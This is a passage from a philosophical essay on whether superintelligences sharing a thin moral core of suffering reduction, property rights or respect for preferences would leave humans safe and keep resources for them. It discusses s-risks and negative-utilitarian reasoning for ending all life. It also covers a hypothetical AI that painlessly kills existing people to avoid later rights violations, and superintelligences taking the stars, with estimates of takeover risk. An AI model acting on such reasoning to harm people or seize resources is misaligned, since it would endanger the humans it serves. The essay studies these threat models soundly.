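| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Equal weight | Suffering weighted 1,000 times | Only suffering counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty universe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insentient machinery | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
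| Machinery run by suffering minds | 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000,000 | −1,000 |
| Common-sense utopia | 100 | 1 | 99 | −900 | −1 |
| Maximal bliss | 1,000,000 | 10 | 999,990 | 990,000 | −10 |

With equal weights, maximal bliss comes first, then common-sense utopia, then the two futures with nobody in them, the empty universe and the insentient machinery. If only suffering counts, those two tie for first, followed by common-sense utopia and then maximal bliss. The machinery run by suffering minds is last on every view.

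Utopia ranks below the empty universe if suffering counts more than 100 times as much as happiness, but bliss does so only if suffering counts more than 100,000 times as much. MacAskill favours weights of 4 to 10, which rank the outcomes in the same order as equal weights do. At a weight of 1,000, moving from suffering machinery to insentient machinery adds 1,000,000 in value, slightly more than the 990,000 added by moving from insentient machinery to bliss.

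If only suffering counts, a scale with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 can break down, because an extinction that ended all suffering would be the best feasible future. A better measure is how much of the suffering that would occur without the core is prevented by it.

### What the core would have to do

The shared moral core will prevent most suffering only if it covers suffering that serves a superintelligence's other goals as well as gratuitous suffering, and only if it outweighs those goals when avoiding suffering means making fewer crystals.

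The agents must then recognise suffering in minds unlike their own. This may be the hardest condition to check, because an agent that gets it wrong will believe it is complying. A superintelligence that accepted Pearce's conjecture would conclude that digital workers can't suffer and might run billions of them. If the conjecture is false, the superintelligence would have created the worst future in the table by mistake.

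Finally, the core must motivate agents to prevent suffering they didn't cause, because a ban on causing suffering would do nothing for wild animals. Knutsson argues that these animals generally fare badly, partly because many species have many offspring, most of which die young.

Suppose each of these four conditions holds for 90 per cent of cases, independently of the others. The core would then prevent about 66 per cent of the suffering (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). That is most of the value at stake on a view that simply adds suffering up, but on a threshold view the outcome could still be a disaster, because the remaining third might include a vast number of tortured lives.

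### Astronomical suffering

A third of the suffering could be an enormous amount if civilisation spreads through space. Researchers call risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale "s-risks". DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* divides them into incidental, agential and natural s-risks.

Incidental s-risks are risks of large-scale suffering as a side effect of pursuing some other goal on a large scale. For example, the crystal-maker could cause suffering among its workers or among the simulated people in its detailed simulations of wars. A shared moral core removes these risks only if it covers suffering that is useful for other goals, and only if it has enough weight relative to those goals.

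Agential s-risks come from intelligent beings who intend harm. Almost any core against suffering would forbid its members to torment others out of sadism. Threats are harder to address because they use suffering as leverage, as when an agent threatens to torture a billion minds unless its rival gives up a galaxy. The core would have to forbid this too, and it would not directly constrain an agent that never accepted it.

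Natural s-risks are risks of vast suffering that no agent causes. Other planets may have animals that live and die like those on Earth, and a shared moral core would help them only if it included a duty to intervene.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), people discussing the long-term future tend to ask whether humanity will die out or build a utopia, and so overlook how much futures without humans could differ. After human extinction, there could be insentient machinery or machinery run by suffering minds. On every view in the table, the second is far worse, so a core that only ensured the machines felt nothing would still achieve a lot.

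MacAskill suspects that people today should generally put more effort into improving good futures than into reducing s-risks, partly because reliable ways to reduce s-risks are so hard to find. If superintelligences came to agree on the core by themselves, they would do much to reduce s-risks without our having to find a way.

### The benevolent world-exploder

Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so a negative utilitarian ruler would have a duty to use it. Smart thought this plainly wicked. According to Knutsson, the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had raised a similar objection to his own moral theory in 1955.

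Popper also believed in tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny, and a world-exploder might violate both. Smart replied that we resist tyranny largely because it leads to misery in the long run, a reason that would not apply if the explosion left no one alive to suffer. Ord reports that Popper later said he had meant his principle of minimizing suffering only as a rule of thumb for public policy.

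Ord adds that the trouble extends beyond doomsday weapons. If most lives contain more bad than good, he argues, then a murder is good for the victim, and the best healthcare system is typically the one that saves the fewest lives. He also claims that no mainstream philosopher has supported negative utilitarianism. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* disputes this and mentions several philosophers who have described their views in similar terms, including J. W. N. Watkins, who called himself "sort of negative utilitarian".

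For human beings this debate is mostly theoretical, since nobody has such a weapon. A superintelligence might.

Knutsson's main reply is that traditional utilitarianism has the same problem, because it can require killing everyone to make room for happier beings. He thinks killing to prevent something worse is less objectionable than killing to create more happiness, and compares the former to a police officer shooting someone who is about to kill. This may show that negative utilitarianism is no worse than traditional utilitarianism, but either theory could still require killing everyone. The comparison with the police is also weak, because most of the people killed would be bystanders.

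He also argues that killing everyone might not reduce suffering. Wild animals would remain if only humans died, and if all life on Earth ended, creatures that suffer could evolve again. Aliens might colonise the space that humans would have used, and treat its inhabitants worse. Using AI to cause extinction could also backfire, as the researcher Brian Tomasik has pointed out, because the AI might spread through space and create far more suffering minds than it had destroyed.

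Much of this would not restrain a superintelligence. It could sterilise the Earth, stay to make sure nothing evolved again, and reach other planets before the aliens did. Knutsson says he is discussing individuals and that the analysis would look quite different for a world government. Superintelligences that agreed with one another would have at least as much power as a world government.

Other replies change the moral view. Mogensen notes that someone can believe an empty universe would be better and still think it wrong to bring one about, because a ranking of outcomes doesn't by itself determine what anyone should do. Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) bases negative utilitarianism on needs instead of pleasure and pain, so that it doesn't imply a duty to end all sentient life. Knutsson and Vinding describe views that put a duty to minimise suffering first but add rights that protect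 life and autonomy.

A duty to prevent suffering that one didn't cause gives an agent a reason to help wild animals, but also a reason to end lives that would contain suffering. A ban on causing suffering gives neither reason. A right to life would rule out the killing, and a right to autonomy would rule out forced sterilisation, but the agents would have to agree on these rights as well.

Even someone who thinks that only suffering counts would give up very little by accepting the rights. In the table, letting common-sense utopia continue means one unit of suffering, while keeping suffering minds out of the machinery prevents 1,000. The rights would therefore reduce what the core achieves by about 0.1%. This assumes that the agents treat the rights as constraints. If they instead weighed the rights against suffering, the 10 units of suffering in the universe of maximal bliss might outweigh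 them.

### Aliens who would abolish pain

Superintelligences acting on a shared core can keep people alive and still take away much of what they value. In Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a human spaceship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own conscious children and consider this the essence of goodness. The Super Happies got rid of their own pain long ago, and both other species horrify them. They plan to change the Babyeaters so that the children they eat are not yet conscious, and to change humans so that nobody feels physical pain, embarrassment or romantic heartbreak any more.

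The Super Happies meet all the conditions for an effective core. They object to suffering even when it is useful, recognise it in aliens, give it great weight, and act to stop suffering they had no part in causing. They don't want to kill anyone. Even so, the human crew see the plan as a catastrophe. In one of the story's two endings, humanity goes through with the change. In the other, the crew cut the aliens off from the rest of humanity by blowing up a star, which kills billions of people who live around it.

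Ord's argument seems to explain the crew's reaction. People often accept some suffering for something better, as when they train hard at the gym or stay hungry to see the end of a film. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness. On a view that gives suffering more than twice the weight of happiness, this exchange is wrong, even though it would make everyone better off.

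But the Super Happies aren't offering humans less happiness, so this can't be the whole objection. The crew want to keep things that are hard to separate from pain, such as courage and grief. Few parents would take a drug that let them feel nothing when their child died.

The Super Happies reasonably answer that human adults also impose pain on children who never agreed to it. Much suffering also has nothing to do with courage or love. Someone with years of untreatable nerve pain might well want the change, and would be right to wonder why the crew's attachment to grief should prevent it. The crew's objection would be much weaker if each adult could choose, but a moral core concerned only with suffering gives the Super Happies no reason to ask them.

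## Respecting the rights of existing people while taking the rest of the universe

The Super Happies would have had to ask people's permission if their shared core had been about rights. Such a core lists things agents may not do to people without consent and leaves the agents free to do anything else. It doesn't tell them to reduce suffering or promote any other goal.

### What side constraints protect

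Side constraints forbid an agent from violating one person's rights even to prevent worse violations, so it may not punish an innocent man to calm a murderous mob. Nozick's reason is that people lead separate lives. It can be sensible to accept a painful operation to avoid worse pain later, because the same person benefits, but when one person suffers for the sake of others, nobody gets both the pain and the benefit. A utilitarian can reply that it is rational to minimise pain whoever feels it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* finds Nozick's argument suggestive but not compelling, so superintelligences might reflect on it and not be persuaded. The scenario assumes that they accept the constraints.

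These rights are negative. Others must leave you alone, but they needn't feed you, rescue you or protect you from a third party. You can also waive them, as boxers do when they agree to a match.

Suppose that superintelligences respect such rights perfectly. They never kill, coerce, defraud or rob a human being, but they take every star that nobody owns and use it to prove theorems and make crystals.

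### Who owns the stars?

A ban on theft doesn't protect a star that nobody owns, so it matters a great deal how someone comes to own one. In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued that people come to own unowned things by mixing their labour with them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asked whether an astronaut who clears a patch of ground on Mars would then own the patch, the planet or the whole universe. He also asked why someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea loses the juice rather than gaining the sea. Perhaps labour creates ownership only when it makes a thing more valuable. In that case, a crystal-maker that dismantles a planet may have no better claim to it than someone who sprays driftwood with pink enamel, Nozick's example of labour that can make a thing less valuable.

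Locke added a proviso that whoever takes something must leave "enough and as good" for others. Nozick considered two readings. On the stringent one, nobody may lose the chance to acquire things, which threatens to rule out permanent property altogether when supplies are limited. If Yusuf takes the last plot and leaves Zoe nothing to take, he wrongs her. But then the person before Yusuf left him nothing he could rightfully take, and so wronged him, and so on back to the first owner. Nozick preferred a weaker reading, on which nobody may end up worse off because they can no longer use what they used to use freely. If someone would end up worse off in this way, the taker may still go ahead if he compensates them.

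The weaker proviso would let superintelligences take nearly everything. Nobody uses distant galaxies except to look at them, and the superintelligences could compensate stargazers. Nozick thought the proviso would be violated only in something like a catastrophe, as when one person owns the only water hole in a desert. The essay *John Locke*, from Libertarianism.org, argues that Nozick misread Locke and that Locke's proviso doesn't forbid making others worse off. On that reading, superintelligences would face even fewer limits on what they could take.

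One of Nozick's examples is more helpful to humans. Someone finds a medicinal substance in a remote place and takes all of it. At first this deprives nobody, since nobody else would have found it. Over time, it becomes more likely that someone else would have, so Nozick suggested limiting the finder's right, for example by restricting who can inherit the substance. Humans might eventually have reached other galaxies by themselves, so perhaps a superintelligence's claim to a galaxy should expire, like a patent. But if humans could have got there only with the help of superintelligences, it is hard to say what they have lost.

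The Sun is different because everybody already uses it. The weaker proviso would let the agents surround the Sun with solar collectors, so long as they left a gap for Earth or supplied equally good light. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light (the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance), so leaving the gap would reduce the agents' energy supply by that fraction.

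Other theories of property give humans more. Varden (2012), in *The Lockean ‘Enough-and-as-Good’ Proviso*, describes the proviso as a way to set each person's fair share of the earth's resources, though she argues that Locke's followers haven't shown how to apply it without undermining one of their guiding intuitions. If we extended fair shares to the 10²² stars within reach, each of eight billion people would be entitled to more than a trillion. Those shares would shrink quickly if superintelligences also counted as claimants and could copy themselves. Humanity might instead claim the universe as common property, but it would then have to justify why people who have never left the solar system own Andromeda. Nozick pointed out that collective ownership needs a justification, just as private ownership does.

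Future people might also have a claim. Those born on Earth will have rights once they exist, and the agents shouldn't leave them without light or water. It is harder to show that taking the galaxies harms them. On a common account, an act harms someone only if she would have been better off without it. But taking the galaxies would change who meets whom and when they have children, so after some centuries nobody alive would have existed otherwise. This is the non-identity problem, and many philosophers respond by rejecting that account of harm. The people who would have lived in other galaxies will never exist, so it is hard to see how anyone could violate their rights.

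### Astronomical waste

Even if the agents wrong nobody, the loss could be enormous. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives humanity loses by delaying the colonisation of space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. He assumed that each star could power 10⁴² computer operations a second and that a human brain needs about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ human minds at once, so each century of delay loses about 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. If minds must be biological and ten billion people live around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

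Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care much more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so making colonisation one percentage point more likely is worth a delay of over ten million years. The argument also works for non-hedonists who value friendship, noble character or beauty, provided they don't give a person's welfare less weight because many others are happy too.

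In the scenario, people never get the stars. The forum entry *Astronomical waste* notes that writers now often use the phrase for failed or flawed expansion, which fits this case better than delayed expansion does. MacAskill lists permanent disempowerment, alongside extinction, among the catastrophes humanity needs to survive.

Suppose the agents left humans the whole Milky Way, and humans used it superbly. On a linear view, this future would still be worth only one 20-billionth as much as the best feasible one. If humans kept only the sunlight that falls on Earth, the fraction would be about 5 × 10⁻³².

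### For people alive now, this could be an excellent outcome

Some moral views put an upper limit on how good a future can be. If that limit is low enough, a superb outcome in the Milky Way alone is about as good as a future can get, unless the superintelligences fill other galaxies with misery. Moral agreement that protects only existing people wouldn't stop them from doing that.

On person-affecting views, outcomes matter only for how they affect people who exist or will exist anyway, so failing to create happy people is no loss. The sunlight that reaches Earth comes to about 20 million watts per person, thousands of times the average person's energy use today, and hardly anyone has plans that require resources from other galaxies. Superintelligences that would never hurt or rob anyone would also be safer to live alongside than most states have been. If they shared even a little of their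 medicine, people alive now could do far better than they would have without superintelligences.

Bostrom pointed out that people alive today might survive long enough to use the resources of space themselves. Extra wealth seems to do little for the already rich today, and he noted that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people of more modest means. But future technology might turn matter into much longer lives and greatly expanded minds, and the benefits might not tail off. In that case, even a person-affecting view would count losing the galaxies as serious. The loss would be less serious if humans kept the Milky Way, which would give each of them about 60 stars.

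It is reasonable to say that merely possible people have no complaint, but the same reasoning implies that nothing goes wrong if the last people on Earth happily choose to have no children and leave the universe empty. Anyone who thinks that would be a terrible loss has to accept that an outcome can be much worse without being worse for anyone, but needn't conclude that the agents have a duty to prevent it. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Mogensen's paper *Staking our future* raises the possibility that bringing about the most valuable outcome is not always morally required.

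### Bostrom's preserve

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discussed a division of the universe that looks similar from Earth. Suppose hedonistic utilitarianism is true and an AI acts on it. The AI might turn all the matter it can reach into "hedonium", which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Everyone would die, because human brains produce pleasure inefficiently. Bostrom preferred to set aside a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, for humans and animals. The AI would still turn a hundred billion other galaxies into hedonium, so it would lose only a small fraction of the good it could achieve. He thought someone could choose this and still place great weight on morality.

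The mathematician Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, disagreed. He argued that the other galaxies will contain the same hedonium either way, so the choice affects only the Milky Way, where the preserve might mean 10²⁴ thriving beings instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. He suggested that appealing to the hedonium elsewhere may be like excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. He admitted that he would prefer the preserve too.

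This objection is convincing if we are certain that hedonism is true. If we aren't, the preserve is useful as insurance against having got morality wrong, and it reduces the amount of hedonium by only one hundred-billionth. D’Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, reports that Bostrom and Carl Shulman later gave hedging against moral error as one reason for humanity to continue.

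Humans in the Milky Way could live identical lives whether hedonium or crystals filled the other galaxies. On a linear hedonist view, the future with hedonium scores almost 1 and the one with crystals scores around one 20-billionth, or less if humans aren't good at producing pleasure. Leaving humans the whole Milky Way is also more than side constraints require. Humans don't own the galaxy, so an agent that only had to respect their rights could take nearly all of it.

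### Side effects and risks

Agents that rebuild a solar system may not be able to respect rights perfectly. Their collectors would give off heat, some of which would reach Earth. Dimming Earth's sunlight by 1 per cent would probably cool the planet by a degree or two. Farmers in Canada could lose crops while people in India escaped deadly heatwaves. A utilitarian would add up the gains and losses, but according to Nozick's argument from separate lives, a benefit to one person can't cancel a harm to another.

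Nozick allowed some boundary crossings if the victim receives full compensation, so the agents might dim the light and pay the Canadians, though they could not compensate anyone who died in a famine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that allowing crossings with compensation fits badly with the rest of his theory, in which using people without their consent is wrong even if they end up no worse off.

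Banning every act that might cause serious harm wouldn't work either, because almost any act might. D'Alessandro considers allowing acts that are safe with a probability above some threshold. The threshold would be arbitrary, and on its own it gives an agent no way to tell which of two forbidden acts is worse, even when the agent is forced to risk either a thousand deaths or human extinction.

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) claim in *The Paralysis Argument* that ordinary constraints on harm forbid nearly everything. If you drive to the supermarket, you slightly delay other drivers. One of them may conceive a child later that day, and the delay may change which of some 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. A different person is then born, and you are partly responsible for everything she does. Over the generations, your drive will lead to some fatal accidents and prevent others.

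They compare this to rolling magic dice that earn you a dollar but also either save a life or kill someone. Believers in constraints would refuse to roll, since saving one person doesn't make up for killing another. By the same reasoning, they shouldn't drive to the supermarket, and should do as little as possible. Many people will still die in accidents if you stay at home, but you only allow those deaths.

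MacAskill and Mogensen regard this conclusion as absurd and want believers in constraints to change their views. They suggest that the best way to avoid the conclusion is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future. The forum essay *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* replies that this doesn't work, because anything that makes a long human future more likely also leads to vast numbers of harms.

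D'Alessandro prefers an answer from the philosopher Charlotte Unruh. She argues that if an act doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm in advance, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. Driving to the supermarket, for example, is as likely to save any given person as to kill her. MacAskill and Mogensen reject answers of this kind with the example of an ambulance that automatically runs over a pedestrian whenever this would save more passengers. Buying such an ambulance could lower everyone's risk, but it still seems wrong.

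Unruh's answer seems good enough for human drivers, who don't know whom they will affect. It would help a superintelligence less, because the better it could predict the effects of its actions, the more often it would know that it was raising a particular person's risk. But a superintelligence could avoid most of these effects by leaving Earth. MacAskill and Mogensen accept that someone sealed off from the world could do as much as she liked, although getting to her shelter would itself affect people. An agent in another galaxy would be almost completely sealed off, so strict constraints might give superintelligences a reason to leave Earth alone and take the rest of the universe.

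A slightly different constraint could be deadly. *Nozick on Rights* (2019), a set of lecture slides, explains that an agent must not break a constraint even to stop itself from breaking it many times later. Some philosophers instead think we should commit a smaller violation now to avoid committing larger ones later. D'Alessandro imagines an AI that holds this view and also believes that creating people wrongs them, because every life contains some harm. If it expected humans to make it help create 10²³ people or more, it might painlessly kill the ten billion who already exist.

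### Giving up rights and losing influence

Humans could also give their rights away. The rights Nozick describes protect a person's choices even when she chooses badly, so they allow an agent to talk her into selling her land or having no children, provided it doesn't lie or threaten her. A superintelligence might be able to persuade almost anyone of almost anything by saying only true things. Agents who agreed that consent matters could still disagree about whether this is coercion, because that depends on what free consent requires.

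Nozick's proviso would prevent the worst result. It forbids anyone to buy all the world's drinkable water, even from willing sellers. Nozick imagined a buyer who secretly makes offers to every owner at once, so that each sells believing she can easily buy more from the others. An agent that bought all the farmland on Earth this way would have to let people keep using enough of it to live, though they might end up as tenants.

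Even if nobody sold anything, humans would have no say over what happened beyond Earth. Many people might not mind, since most of us have little influence even over our own governments. But people who can't defend themselves are safe only while the agents keep to the core. They would also have to buy protection, because Nozick's rights don't include a right to it. An agent that could easily deflect an asteroid heading for Earth would violate nobody's rights by letting it hit.

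## Respecting preferences: a short principle that could carry human values with it

An agent that gave even slight weight to what people want would deflect the asteroid. The principle "give some weight to what other agents want" is very short. It doesn't mention friendship, music or jokes, but humans want these things, so an agent that follows the principle has a reason to leave room for them.

A building contract works in a similar way when it requires the builder to follow the local fire code. One sentence brings in hundreds of pages of rules, including some that neither party has read. Importing values by reference is probably the best answer a defender of the thin core has to complexity of value. Human values can be as complicated as you like, because the agents only have to agree on where to find them. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute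 (MIRI), accept this point in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that pointing an AI at what humans are trying to do avoids the apparently hopeless task of listing every human desire, but they think nobody could point an AI this way reliably with today's methods.

The principle even covers values that a superintelligence would never come to share. A superintelligence with no child of its own to favour can still give weight to Maria's wish for her child to do well. It can also see that people want to go on telling jokes, even if it doesn't find them funny.

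In his essay *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith treats this kind of responsiveness as a key part of being nice. If you woke up in an alien civilisation with the power to kill everyone in it, the fact that the aliens didn't want to die would itself be a reason not to kill them. He contrasts this with just having better taste in how to arrange matter. A utilitarian who wants the universe full of pleasure has better taste than Clippy, the paperclip maximiser of the title, but in theory both would use your atoms for what they value.

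### How an agent would follow the principle

The agent has to find the other agents, work out what they want, correct for their mistakes, weigh their wants against one another, and act.

Even finding the agents is difficult. Economists usually start with a list of people, but a physical description of the world contains only particles. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, worked on this problem using cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. An agent in such a world is just a region of the grid. He used Bayesian inference to get from an agent's behaviour to its preferences. In its basic form, the inference is

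P(u | b) ∝ P(b | u) × P(u),

where b is the behaviour and u is a utility function, a numerical description of what the agent might want. Suppose a woman walks past a café that sells tea and queues for ten minutes at one that sells coffee. "She prefers coffee" predicts this well. "She enjoys queueing" predicts it too, but was less plausible to begin with. Oesterheld says that his formalisation isn't ready for practical use.

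If the woman is queueing because she wrongly believes the coffee is decaffeinated, the agent should presumably consider what she would want if she knew the truth. Call her corrected utility function u*. The agent then gives every other agent i a weight wᵢ and adds up the results:

W(x) = Σ wᵢuᵢ*(x).

Finally, an agent with its own goal G picks the outcome x that maximises G(x) + κW(x), where κ is how much it cares about what others want. A pure preference utilitarian would drop G. An agent with a tiny κ would pursue G but give way when others wanted something badly and it had little to lose.

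### Arguments that any rational agent must accept it

Hare thought the logic of moral language leads to a principle like this. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he imagined wanting to move someone's bicycle to park a car. If I say that I ought to move it, I am prescribing that anyone in exactly this situation do the same, even if I were the cyclist and had the cyclist's wishes. Hare added that if I fully know how much the cyclist wants the bicycle left alone, I will want just as strongly that people leave it alone if I am ever in the cyclist's place. I then have to weigh both wishes as if they were mine. Doing this for everyone affected gives a form of preference utilitarianism.

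Critics usually attack the step from knowing to wanting. I can know that I would crave heroin if I were an addict and still hope that nobody would give me any. A crystal-maker could likewise know how much humans want to live and still prescribe that anyone with a human body should be turned into crystals, including itself if it had one. Hare also admitted that his argument does not apply to someone who makes no moral judgements.

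Alan Gewirth started from action instead of language. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he argued that anyone who acts must regard her purposes as worth pursuing. She must therefore regard freedom and a basic level of wellbeing as necessary, since she can't pursue any purpose without them. Gewirth inferred that she has to claim a right to both on the grounds that she is an agent with purposes. To be consistent, he argued, she must then grant the same right to every other such agent. He called this the principle of generic consistency. Bernard Williams objected to the step from needing freedom to claiming a right to it. I can want you not to interfere with me, and try hard to stop you, without thinking that you have any reason to leave me alone.

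Christine Korsgaard's argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) begins with the human ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. We answer by relying on some idea of who we are, such as a parent or a doctor. She argued that these roles give us reasons only because we value ourselves as beings who need reasons, and that we must then value the same capacity in others, because reasons are by nature shareable. In a reply in the same book, Cohen imagined a Mafioso who has thought about his life and sincerely lives by a code of strength and honour. Korsgaard answered that the Mafioso would give up his role if he reflected far enough. That may be true of a human who grew up among other people, but it is harder to see what would lead a crystal-maker to do the same.

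Other philosophers base morality on agreement. For T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. This gives agents a reason to act morally if they want to be able to justify themselves to others, but a crystal-maker may not want that. Jürgen Habermas held that anyone who argues seriously presupposes that everyone affected may object freely and that the better argument should win, so it is self-contradictory to argue for a rule while silencing the people it harms. But the crystal-maker would have to follow these rules only while it was arguing, and it could stop arguing and begin mining.

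These arguments explain fairly well why an agent cares about its own wants, but much less well why it must care about anyone else's. The scenario helps a little, because Hare allowed that an agent could escape his argument by making no moral judgements, and agents who share a moral core do make them. They might also reach the principle by an argument nobody has thought of yet. But given the current arguments, a superintelligence could reject the principle without making an obvious mistake.

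### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that designers build such a principle into an AI rather than rely on the AI to reason its way there. The AI would predict what humans would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we ..." (quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*), then act on the wishes that converged.

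This is also import by reference, but it refers only to humans. According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky's reasons for consulting all of humanity, rather than just the programmers, included fairness and "not being a jerk". Carlsmith thinks these reasons could also support including AIs with moral status, if such AIs already shared the world with us. It would be prejudice to exclude them because they aren't human, and a difference in values could justify excluding many humans too.

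Superintelligences that reached the principle by reflection would have no reason to single out humans, so they would presumably start by applying it to every being that wants things. That would include humans without anyone having to program it, but humans would have to share the agents' concern with all the others.

### Who counts, and what they really want

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* discusses which entities count as agents, how to compare the strength of their preferences, and the tension between weighting agents by power and weighting them by number. Both weightings could harm humans, because weighting by power would give them very little influence among superintelligences and weighting by number would favour whoever is most numerous. Soares and Yudkowsky imagine an AI that counts all life forms almost equally and builds a paradise for nematodes,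 the most numerous animals.

Requiring consciousness would rule out some candidates, but Carlsmith is unsure that it is the right test. Aliens whose minds work differently might examine human brains and decide that we lack whatever they consider essential. He tentatively suggests asking how sophisticated and agent-like a mind is, and whether it would have been a good partner to cooperate with in other circumstances. By that standard, a superintelligence that wants crystals has an excellent claim to have its preferences respected, while a newborn baby's claim is weak.

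Some preferences don't seem to deserve any weight. Carlsmith thinks pure preference utilitarianism fails partly because of sadists. If a sadist's wish to watch torture counts for something, the wishes of enough sadists could outweigh the victim's. The agents could exclude such wishes, or rule out torture with a side constraint, but they would then have to agree on more than the short principle.

They would also have to agree on how far to correct people's wants. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that an AI that granted wishes exactly as stated might end humanity the first time somebody wished for everyone's death. One that fixed on the values of the 2020s might still be enforcing them tens of thousands of years later. In discussing moral norms, Bostrom uses the term "extrapolation distance" for how far we idealise people's actual attitudes. Removing a simple factual error is a short distance,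 while asking what people would think after a million years of careful reflection is a very long one. If the agents extrapolate our wants only a short distance, they preserve our confusions, but if they go a long way, they may give us something that nobody alive would recognise as what they wanted.

### Changing wants and creating new ones

A preference is satisfied when the world is the way the person wants it to be. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* describes preference utilitarianism as the view that we should bring about this match. But an agent can do so by changing either the world or the preference. If people want forests and the agent wants the land, it could leave the forests standing or make people stop wanting them.

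The agents could try to prevent this by counting only what people wanted before anyone interfered. Taken strictly, that would freeze humanity's present wants, including the spiteful ones we might have outgrown. A better rule would respect people's preferences about how their wants change. Most people are happy to change their minds after a good conversation or a new experience, but would refuse to let a machine rewire them. This rule works for people with a clear view on the matter, but helps less with babies, whose wants will certainly change and who have no opinion about how.

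An agent could also raise W by creating beings that are easy to please. In a 1998 example from the philosopher Christoph Fehige, we paint a tree in Sydney red and give a woman called Kate a pill that makes her want the tree to be red. We seem to have done her no good. A superintelligence could similarly build 10²⁰ minds whose only desire is that seven be a prime number. If all these satisfied desires count, raising W this way might take far fewer resources than raising it by looking after humans.

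Fehige concluded that creating a want and satisfying it is no better than never creating it. This solves the problem of Kate, but it also means that an empty universe, with no unsatisfied wants, is as good as a universe can be. The agents could instead count only the preferences of agents that already exist. Whether there are future generations would then depend on whether people alive now want them. Most people probably do, so the agents would still have a reason to keep humanity going.

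### Ten billion people among 10²⁰ digital minds

If 10¹⁰ humans live among 10²⁰ digital minds and the agents weigh everyone equally, humans have about one ten-billionth of the total weight. How much humans get from so small a share depends on what the digital minds want and how the agents use the weights.

If the digital minds dislike biological life and want it gone, humans will probably lose. The digital minds' preference outweighs the humans' if each digital mind cares even slightly more than a ten-billionth as much as each human does. Carlsmith would call this a meddling preference, since it concerns what others do in their own space. Liberal societies usually give such preferences little or no weight, but counting everyone's preferences equally doesn't exclude them.

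If the digital minds want Earth only as raw material, humans do far better. Earth's mass is about 60 tonnes per digital mind. Suppose each mind already has an equal share of the 10²² stars within reach, or about 100 stars, and values material in proportion to its mass. Then 60 tonnes is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ of what it has. Summed over all 10²⁰ minds, the loss from sparing Earth is only a thirty-millionth of what one mind has. If the agents put everybody's wants on the same scale, a single human's strong wish to keep Earth would outweigh that loss.

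The agents might also divide up resources instead of adding up wants. The table shows what humans would get under four rules.

| Rule | Humanity's share | Share per person |
|---|---|---|
| Divide all reachable stars equally among all minds | 10¹² stars | 100 stars |
| Keep all but a billionth of the stars for the agents' own goals, and divide the rest equally | 1,000 stars | One ten-millionth of a star |
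| Divide only the Sun's light equally | 4 × 10¹⁶ watts | 4 million watts |
| Guarantee humans a millionth of the stars | 10¹⁶ stars | A million stars |

A human body runs on about 100 watts, so even 4 million watts per person is ample. But humanity's equal share of the Sun's light is only about 22 per cent of the light that now falls on Earth. People could live in great comfort on that in sealed habitats, but the oceans would freeze. To keep the forests and the whales, humanity would need more than an equal share, or would need the agents to notice how little the extra sunlight matters to anyone else.

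Equal shares also shrink when digital minds copy themselves. If their number grew a billionfold, humanity's share of the stars would fall from a trillion to about a thousand. A guaranteed share wouldn't shrink, but "give weight to what other agents want" doesn't imply that humans should have one. The agents would need another principle, perhaps that those who were there first keep a fixed portion, which would make the core longer.

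Humans could get almost everything they want under several of these rules, because most of what they want takes few resources by cosmic standards. The exception is someone who wants the galaxies to be full of friendship and art. What fills the galaxies would depend largely on what the digital minds want, but if those minds are conscious and lead good lives, the future might be excellent even by her standards.

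### How little concern would be enough?

Soares argued in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023) that even the wish for strange alien minds to flourish in their own way is a human value. He wrote that he would welcome a future full of artificial minds having weird kinds of fun, but didn't expect AIs to produce one. We may be fond of an ant queen and hope that she gets what she wants, but this doesn't make her fond of us.

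Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed that such values aren't guaranteed, but he thought Soares and Yudkowsky were far too confident that AIs would care nothing about humans. He argued that people care a little about what weaker creatures want, and that humanity as a whole would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on protecting the preferences of weak agents. Humans are the only very intelligent minds we have observed, so it would be odd to be confident that AIs will care a million times less. Sparing us might take only a trillionth of the universe's resources. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at around 50 per cent.

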